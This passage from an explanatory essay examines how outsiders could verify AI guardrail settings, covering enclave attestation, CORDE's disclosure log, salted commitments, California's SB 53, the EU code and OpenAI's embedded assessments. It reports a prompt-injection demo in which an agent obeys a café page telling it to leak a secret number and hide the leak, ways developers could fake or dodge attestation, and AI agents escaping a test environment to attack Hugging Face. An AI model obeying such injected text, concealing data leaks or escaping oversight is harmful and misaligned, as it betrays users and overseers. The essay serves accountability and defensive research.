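2. The developer then loads the private agent. The measurement is already complete, so it doesn't cover the agent or reveal anything about it.
3. When a message x arrives, the wrapper runs the agent, applies the guardrail and produces a response r.
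4. The enclave signs a document containing the measurement and the value d = H(x, r).
5. The user recomputes both hashes and checks Amazon's signature.

Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with GPT-5.1 as the underlying model. They then tampered with it, changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should. This shows they implemented the checks correctly, but any sound hash and signature would catch such crude changes.

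The enclave made the guardrails and the responses take 25% to 38% longer, because the data has to go through extra encryption and network proxies. These percentages are rough, since response times varied a lot between messages. Producing an attestation took about another 100 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds.

The machine with the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a basic machine that could run OpenClaw without one. Most of the difference comes from the machine's size, since everything in the enclave has to fit in memory. A company that already rents large servers would probably see a much smaller increase.

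The weakest number in the study is about the guardrail itself. Jin and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, an open model that labels text as safe or unsafe, and tried it on a collection of chatbot messages called ToxicChat. It caught 54% of the unsafe content (its recall), and 59% of what it flagged was really unsafe (its precision). The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56

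So a user could have valid proof that a filter ran, and the filter would still miss nearly half of the unsafe content. Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

The prototype's attestation also didn't cover Llama Guard, which ran outside the enclave. The wrapper called it through another company's API, so the attestation showed that the wrapper would send the text to that company, but not which model the company then used. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

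### Why the guardrail has to be public

The user needs the wrapper's code to compute the expected measurement. The user, or someone they trust, also has to read the code to learn what the measured program does, because a program called "sedative filter" could let every message through and still have a valid measurement. Reading the code also confirms that the value d comes from the user's message and the response they received.

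But a public guardrail is easier to beat. Jin and colleagues worry mainly about the agent's own developer, who can practise against the guardrail until the agent's misleading answers get past it. Their example is a financial news agent that gives false advice with a valid proof attached. For a large AI company, ordinary attackers are the bigger concern, because publishing a trained classifier would let them practise offline.

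### A public wrapper with secret rules

A salted hash could remove the need to publish the rules, though not the need to publish the wrapper. The enclave already accepts a secret agent after it has measured the wrapper, and the developer could load secret rules in the same way. The wrapper would hash the rules and their salts into a commitment c, apply those rules to each message, and add c to the signed data:

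d = H(x, r, c)

The server would return c along with the answer. The user would check the measurement against the published wrapper, and c against the developer's configuration log. The wrapper computes c from the settings it is applying, so the developer can't pair the identifier of one configuration with the behaviour of another.

The two-digit numbers from the configuration log show how this would work. On day 17 the developer logged a root of 89, based on a threshold of 0.70. Suppose it loaded a threshold of 0.90 instead, with the same salt of 46. The wrapper would do this:

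1. commit(2, 46, 90) = 14
2. node(67, 14) = 11
3. node(11, 24) = 49

The man's attestation would contain 49, which isn't in the log. The same would happen if an engineer raised the threshold by hand in an emergency, as long as the wrapper offers no other way to change a setting. Anyone can read the wrapper's code to check that it doesn't.

The user can no longer judge the rules at the time. The commitment might be to an empty list, and every check would still succeed until somebody opened the commitment. An auditor's statement about c, registered with a SCITT transparency service, would help, but the user would then be relying on the auditor.

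The rules also have to be plain data. If the file could contain code, that code might switch off the check from inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues see the same danger in the private agent, and suggest allowing developers to load only prompts and other text that the machine can't execute. A threshold or a list of blocked terms meets that condition. So do a classifier's weights, which are only numbers, but nobody could tell from them alone what the classifier would block, even after the developer opened the commitment.

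A developer could also load an old configuration. If it brought back January's rules on 3 March, c would match a genuine but outdated entry in the log, so the user's software would have to check that c belongs to the current day. Including a fresh random number in the request would show that the server hadn't prepared the attestation in advance.

### Recording before acting

Another remedy is to make the server log each configuration before using it. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, a system built around a rule of this kind, although CORDE protects users' private data and does not deal with filter settings.

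CORDE runs a language model in a confidential virtual machine, a TEE large enough to hold a whole operating system, so that the company providing the service can't read users' prompts. An agent still has to send some information out, for example to search the web. Under CORDE's "Confine or Declare" rule, nothing derived from a user's data may leave until the system has recorded its exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log the user can read. If the log doesn't confirm the record, the data stays inside.

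In a demonstration, a user gave an agent a secret reference number and told it not to share the number. Later the user asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a malicious instruction to send the number to another address and not to mention it. The agent obeyed, and its reply contained only the opening hours. CORDE didn't prevent the leak, but the log recorded the outgoing request, including the number, so the user could discover the leak.

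CORDE's code is structured to keep user data from being sent out until the log has confirmed the record. It wraps the data in a special type, and the functions that send data out accept only a different type, which the program can create only after that confirmation. A separate tool then searches the code for other ways data could leave, such as writing to a file. It took under eight minutes to check the agent's code and the libraries it uses. Users still have to trust some parts of the system, such as the software that runs the language model.

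Shiina and colleagues measured how much CORDE slowed an agent on 723 tasks that used imitation versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The average task took 154.34 seconds with CORDE and 153.66 without it, an increase of 0.44%. Each record took about 43 milliseconds. The comparison system also ran in a confidential virtual machine, so the increase includes the time spent keeping the log but not any slowdown from the TEE. The researchers also compared the log with the 13,402 tool requests that had left the machine, and every request had a matching record.

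The same rule could work for safety settings. Before applying a new threshold, the measured program would log a commitment to it and wait for confirmation. Removing this check would change the program's measurement, whereas a developer could secretly switch off a check based on Sigsum's sign-if-logged tool. If the log were as fast as CORDE's, the wait would be short enough for an emergency.

### Two attested services with different logs

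CORDE keeps its log in a second TEE, but a user can verify both services and still be deceived. Suppose the provider starts two copies of the log software, A and B. The model's machine records everything in A, but the provider shows the user B, which is empty. Both services' attestations are still valid, because B runs the same program as A and so has the same measurement.

This is a kind of split view, and checking each service separately can't reveal it. Witnesses wouldn't catch it either, because A and B are separate logs and each has a consistent history. To prevent this, CORDE gives every log an identity. When a log starts, it generates a new key pair inside its TEE, and the private key never leaves. The machine that runs the model is bound to one log's public key and reports which one. The user then accepts only records whose signatures trace back to that key, so B's records fail the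 check.

A developer could record a loose filter configuration in one log and show the public a different log. An attestation would therefore have to identify the log as well as the configuration.

CORDE also numbers each user's records and signs the latest number, so users can tell when a record is missing. But if enough of the log's machines crash, a replacement starts with new keys and can't authenticate the old records. To the user, this may look the same as a provider hiding something. Shiina and colleagues assume that providers will avoid causing visible errors because these would reduce trust. That is reasonable in everyday business, but a developer facing a lawsuit might prefer an unexplained crash to a damaging record.

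### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

In August 2026 OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system that examines customers' data for signs of misuse without letting OpenAI's staff read it. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), some business customers use its API on the condition that it doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. But some misuse becomes visible only when several requests are viewed together, and the system is meant to look for such patterns automatically.

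The content stays on the customer's own systems. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the content encrypted and the customer would control the keys. If the system finds a problem, OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the misuse. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the content, for instance to appeal. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report them, and it keeps them for manual review. In another post, *pacing our model development*, OpenAI said that its systems discard the data after analysis.

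*OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* reports that the rollout began in September. Shiina and colleagues cite OpenAI's technical white paper, *Private Safety Processing Overview*, published on 22 September. They say each review can release only a limited, predefined signal, but it is an open question how much information many reviews could reveal together. They suggest that a log like CORDE's would let users inspect each disclosure.

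OpenAI's August announcement gives outsiders no way to verify the safety software. It doesn't mention attestation, published measurements or source code. A customer that stores its own content could perhaps record what the system reads, and customers can compare the alerts they receive with their own data. But neither check shows which rules OpenAI applied or whether they ran on every request, so outsiders have to trust OpenAI's description of both.

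Private Inference, which OpenAI began testing with a few business customers in November 2026, may offer more because it runs the model itself on confidential hardware. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this hardware "attested confidential environments" and that outsiders can independently verify its security. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese report on the same test, notes that OpenAI had not yet disclosed how the service works. Customers will have nothing to compare a signed hash with unless OpenAI also publishes the measurements they should expect and enough detail about the software behind those measurements.

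Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in the abstract of a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, that attestation and related techniques can support guardrails as well as privacy, and give "stronger, auditable guarantees" than a written policy. Tetali also lists software updates among the challenges. They are a particular problem for safety configuration, which can change several times a day. If the rules were part of the measured program, every change would produce a new measurement for outsiders to examine. Keeping the rules in a separate file that the program hashes would leave the measurement the same until the program itself changed.

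None of this would help the man with the screenshot if he had been using an ordinary ChatGPT account. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cites a report that the system doesn't cover consumer plans.

### What users still have to trust

Attestation moves much of the trust from the developer to whoever makes the hardware. Users of Proof-of-Guardrail have to trust Amazon to measure the program correctly and protect the signing keys. Users of CORDE depend on the makers of the processors. Anyone who obtained a valid signing key could attest to software that had never run. Amazon at least has no stake in the reputation of a Telegram bot that runs on its servers. In Private Cloud Compute, Apple designs the chips, writes the software and operates the servers, so a user who distrusts Apple gains less from its hardware's signature.

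TEEs can also leak secrets through side channels, which are by-products of a computation such as how long it takes or how it uses memory. Shiina and colleagues exclude timing attacks and similar attacks on the processor from CORDE's guarantees. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used cheap equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secrets from Intel and AMD TEEs. In some cases, these secrets included the keys that sign attestations.

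That attack requires physical access to the server, which gives customers some reassurance about remote hackers. It gives them less reassurance about whether the developer is telling the truth, because the developer or its cloud supplier may have that access.

An attestation covers a setting loaded after the measurement only if the measured program hashes that setting and reports the hash. An auditor therefore has to check which hash, if any, covers each configuration item. In the Proof-of-Guardrail prototype, no hash covered the agent's prompts or the weights of Llama Guard.

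A developer can also attest to only some of its servers and send part of its traffic to others. Apple's phones would refuse to use an unattested server, but the man would have received his answer from one without any warning. The developer's own app could check the attestation, but then the man would have to trust the app.

### The cost of attesting a frontier model

Neither study measured the resources needed to attest a frontier model in full. Jin and colleagues left GPT-5.1 outside the enclave and called it through an API. CORDE ran a 32-billion-parameter model on a single Nvidia H100, an AI processor that can work inside the protected environment. The largest models run on many processors at once, and the attestation would have to cover all of them and the connections between them. Capacity seems to have been a constraint for OpenAI. According to IT之家, the employee in charge of Private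 Inference said in November that the company was still acquiring confidential-computing capacity to expand the test.

Attesting only the filter would be much cheaper. The main model could run on ordinary servers, as it did for Jin and colleagues, while every question and answer passed through an attested filter. The man couldn't be sure which model had answered him, but his complaint is about the filter. Checking text against a list of blocked drugs takes almost no computing power. A classifier that is itself a language model would need more, and perhaps its own protected processor.

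The attestation would also have to cover whatever decides which messages the filter sees. In a two-stage system like Anthropic's, attesting only the second classifier wouldn't show whether the first had passed it the man's question.

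## Redacted publication and inspection by auditors

An older way to make a secret document checkable is to publish it with the sensitive parts blacked out and let someone trustworthy read the full version. In the sedative case, the developer would have announced in February that it blocks dosage questions about certain drugs, blacked out the drugs' names, and shown the full list to an auditor. This needs no cryptography, and several governments have written versions of it into law. But the man with the screenshot would have to rely on the auditor's reading of the list.

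### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the most computationally demanding models. These developers must publish two kinds of document.

The first is a frontier AI framework. According to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's summary, the framework must describe how the company assesses its models for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, protects its systems and governs itself. The second is a transparency report, which the company must publish by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use, and large developers must add summaries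 of their risk assessments. A system card can serve as the report.

The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore requires a public changelog of material changes.

Companies may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes that they must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

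A redaction that follows these rules might read "[Names of 11 drugs removed, because the list would show which drugs the filter misses.]" From that, the man would know that a list existed, roughly how long it was and that the company still had to have a copy, and his lawyer would know what to ask for.

The sedative rule would probably never appear in such a document. SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One man's overdose is far below that. Even for a filter against biological weapons, the framework has to describe the company's approach to safeguards but doesn't have to include the text of a rule. If the rule was never in the document, the company hasn't redacted it, so the five-year duty doesn't apply.

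Changes to a filter can fall outside the 30-day duty for the same reason. Suppose a company promises in its framework to use classifiers to block dangerous biology questions. Raising the blocking threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 could let many more of those questions through while the framework remained accurate. A big enough change might count as a substantial modification of the model and require a new transparency report, but the company describes in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial.

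### Keeping a text and showing it to someone

SB 53 makes companies keep the unredacted text but doesn't give officials a right to read it on request. According to LegiPlex's summary, an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have given the Attorney General access to developers' unredacted safety protocols. It would also have made developers keep each protocol, with "records and dates of any updates or revisions", for as long as the model was available plus five years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor".

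Officials can still use a subpoena, but a company may disclose little in response. In November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when its AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications", and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

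These are one side's allegations. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. The case also concerns security incidents, and Bonta brought it under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Still, a man with one screenshot should expect a long wait for a list of drugs if a state's attorney general has trouble getting unredacted records about a well-known attack.

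### New York, the EU and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally resembled SB 1047. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep the unredacted protocol, including the dates of revisions, while they deployed the model and for five years afterwards. Officials could have read it on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced most of this with provisions modelled on SB 53. The final law takes effect in January 2027.

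The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives officials more information than the public. A company that signs the safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework within five business days of adopting or updating it. The framework must include a changelog with version numbers, dates and reasons. Companies must publish summaries of the framework and of their reports on individual models only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information.

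The code also covers more of the safety configuration. The report on each model must include the system prompt and describe the safeguards, and the company must keep detailed descriptions of the safeguards for at least ten years after it puts the model on the market. A description of a filter may not include its rules, however. "A classifier blocks questions about nerve agents" would be a description, but the AI Office would have to ask for the blocked terms and the threshold.

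Companies update these reports only occasionally, so an official who looked up 3 March might find the prompt from the previous autumn.

Illinois's SB 315 also requires audits, which could in principle fill some of these gaps because an auditor can ask for documents that companies don't have to publish. How much this helps depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor checking whether a company followed its published framework would have no particular reason to open a list of sedatives.

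The EU code covers system prompts, but none of these laws clearly requires a company to publish or preserve every version of its filter rules. They mostly govern higher-level documents that describe how the company chooses its safeguards.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's 20-page or so *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code.

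The framework's section on change management allows several senior staff and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to propose updates. The legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are required. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the board of OpenAI Ireland for oversight. OpenAI then publishes the changes and the reasons for them in a changelog within 30 days. It also reassesses the whole framework at least once a year.

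This is better than OpenAI's model release notes because the entries have to include reasons, and a missing entry could put the company in breach of a legal duty. But the changelog covers only the framework, which mentions classifiers as one of several monitoring tools and gives no filter rules or system prompts. The framework's thresholds are levels of model capability, such as whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon.

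OpenAI also describes when it will update its reports on individual models for the EU. For its most capable models, it considers every six months whether an update is needed, and it won't regard one as necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. Loosening a filter doesn't change a model's capabilities, but it could still trigger an update under another provision if OpenAI had reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risks had been "materially undermined". Switching off the biology filter would presumably meet that standard, but deleting a sedative from a list would not.

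### The embedded assessments

Auditors can inspect more when a company invites them in. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from the inside. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce all study AI models for safety problems.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
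| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal alignment tests are any good | Six weeks from early December, one public report |

The assessors can see some of what OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying this should help them "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". The announced assessments don't cover ChatGPT's filters, because this first phase concentrates on models during training and internal use. The terms are still the best available guide to what an auditor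 of safety configuration could expect.

Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' raw reasoning. They will also see selected tests, many transcripts of earlier runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can request more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions.

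Transluce controls what its report says, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The Safety and Security Committee receives the complete version. Disagreements go first to a contact at OpenAI and then to its executives and the committee, which Transluce can also approach directly. This is a reasonable route for a dispute about access, although every step stays within OpenAI and its parent foundation.

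A secret filter rule is non-public information, so an auditor who had read the sedative rule under these terms could say that it was badly written, but OpenAI could ask the auditor to remove the passage showing why. METR worked under a similar restriction for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The participating companies shared non-public information, received private reports, and approved what METR could disclose.

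Apollo has negotiated some protection against abuse of this right. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can also publicly describe its working conditions, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". SB 53 similarly requires a description of what has been removed, but the company writes it instead of the auditor.

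### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic had already pledged to host embedded evaluators with employee-level access when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. Anthropic seems not to have published terms as specific as OpenAI's by mid-November.

Anthropic's existing arrangements involve outsiders at a later stage. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, according to the July 2026 version of its Transparency Hub, a page about its safety commitments. Independent parties review the reports, which explain the company's safeguards and whether it should continue developing and deploying its models. These reviewers assess the company's argument, and they could accept it without seeing any blocked-term list.

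Like OpenAI, Anthropic keeps its legal and voluntary documents separate. The Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, addresses SB 53 and other regulation, while the Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company considers best practice. Neither replaces the published system prompts as a record of live settings.

### What an auditor can find out

An auditor's main advantage over a hash is being able to judge whether a rule is sound. Suppose the developer opens its commitment to the sedative rule, and the rule turns out to block "diazepam" but not "Valium". A pharmacist would see at once that this is a mistake. An auditor with access to the filter could also try hundreds of questions with brand names, slang and misspellings, then tell the developer privately which ones got through.

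A commitment covers only the settings that the developer chose to include, but an auditor can also ask an engineer whether anything else determines which answers reach free accounts. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, such as whether a company's monitors cover every deployment. Nobody can find that out by testing a finished model through its public interface.

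Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, on the value of talking to employees: "They tell you what you're missing." Such conversations are probably the best available answer to the completeness question. If the exception that staff added on 1 March had caused trouble, an engineer might mention it, even though no log entry would have led the auditor to it.

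### Dependence on access

The same argument counts against audits in which the company controls whom the auditors talk to. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to. According to Boise State Public Radio, if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Von Arx pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet.

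Even when an employee reveals something, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm. If an engineer mentioned the exception of 1 March and OpenAI stayed silent, readers might learn only that Apollo couldn't publish something.

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that, and Mowshowitz agrees, though he is glad the programme exists. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, and notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) I think the criticism of the word "independent" is fair, but a company has good reasons to screen people who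 will handle unreleased models, and these assessors can at least publish complaints about their access.

Auditors can also have too much material to read. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit had six days on site in total, and there was so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, saying the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". A year of daily changes to prompts, classifiers and routing rules could cause the same problem, although comparing two versions of a short list is much easier than reconstructing what hundreds of agents did.

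### Conflicts of interest

An auditor that hopes for more work from a company has a reason to soften its criticism. The four assessors differ a good deal in this respect. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and desks from OpenAI, but it hopes for a larger assessment in early 2027. Apollo has worked with OpenAI before on training meant to stop models from scheming. Goodfire's role includes helping to debug models and improve their alignment, so it may assess problems it is also being asked to fix.

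OpenAI's protocols have sections on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, which are common ways to manage such conflicts in other industries. Transluce will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard on minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but they may not know by how much.

Publication can be slow for better reasons. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. If an auditor discovers that "Valium" gets past the filter, a week's delay to fix it protects people. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* largely reserves such delays for security vulnerabilities that attackers could soon exploit and developers can fix, and puts most problems with a model's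 behaviour in a separate category. Without a limit like this, a developer could delay publication of almost any embarrassing result by calling it a vulnerability.

### Dates outside the visit

An audit also covers a limited period. Transluce's six weeks are about 12% of a year, and a developer that knows the dates can get its filters in order beforehand. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least quarterly. Even then, an auditor can't watch every server, and most disputes will be about a day when no auditor was checking.

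An auditor who arrives in July has to rely on records to check which rules were in place on 3 March. If the developer allows it, they can read the rule file, its edit history and the messages of the people who changed it. All of these records come from the developer's computers, so the developer could forge them. An auditor might notice a clumsy forgery, such as a rule dated February that mentions a drug approved in May, but a careful forgery would look like a genuine old file.

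### Showing the auditor a committed file

A prior commitment removes this particular doubt. Suppose the developer kept the configuration log described earlier, and the auditor wants to inspect the list of blocked drugs for day 17, which was 3 March. The developer hands over the list and its salt, 19. The auditor hashes the list, gets 8, and works up the tree:

1. commit(3, 19, 8) = 90
2. node(90, 98) = 24
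3. node(31, 24) = 89
4. node(45, 89) = 82

The witnesses signed 82 on 3 March, so this is the list the developer fixed that day. If someone had added "Valium" in June, the list might hash to 62 instead. The four steps would then give 52, 58, 91 and 88, and 88 doesn't match the signed 82.

The auditor can now publish a statement that the list behind entry 17 contained diazepam but no brand names. This tells the man what he needs to know and keeps the rest of the list secret. He still has to trust the auditor's reading, but no longer has to trust the developer to have given the auditor the right file. A second auditor could later open the same entry and check the first one's work.

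Auditors can judge whether a list is any good, and the log provides a record for the days when they aren't present. An honest developer also benefits, because it can show that it didn't improve the file just for the inspection.

The same method would improve redacted documents. SB 53 requires a company to keep the text behind each black bar for five years, but someone who finally reads it has no way to know that it is the original. The company could print a salted hash in place of each removed passage:

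"[Names of 11 drugs removed for public safety. Hash: 4e1b...]"

When the company releases a redacted passage and its salt, anyone can check the passage against the hash in an old copy of the document. Each passage needs its own salt, as with the commitments described earlier. Publishing the hashes takes almost no effort, and the method would work equally well in the reports that assessors have to redact at OpenAI's request.

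Commitments could also help assessors check what employees tell them. If an engineer mentioned an exception that staff added on 1 March, the assessor could ask to see the entries for 1 and 2 March and compare the rules. A difference would be documentary evidence of the change, so the assessor might be able to confirm it without relying on the engineer's account. The developer could still refuse, but it would be refusing to open two specific files that it had publicly committed to having.
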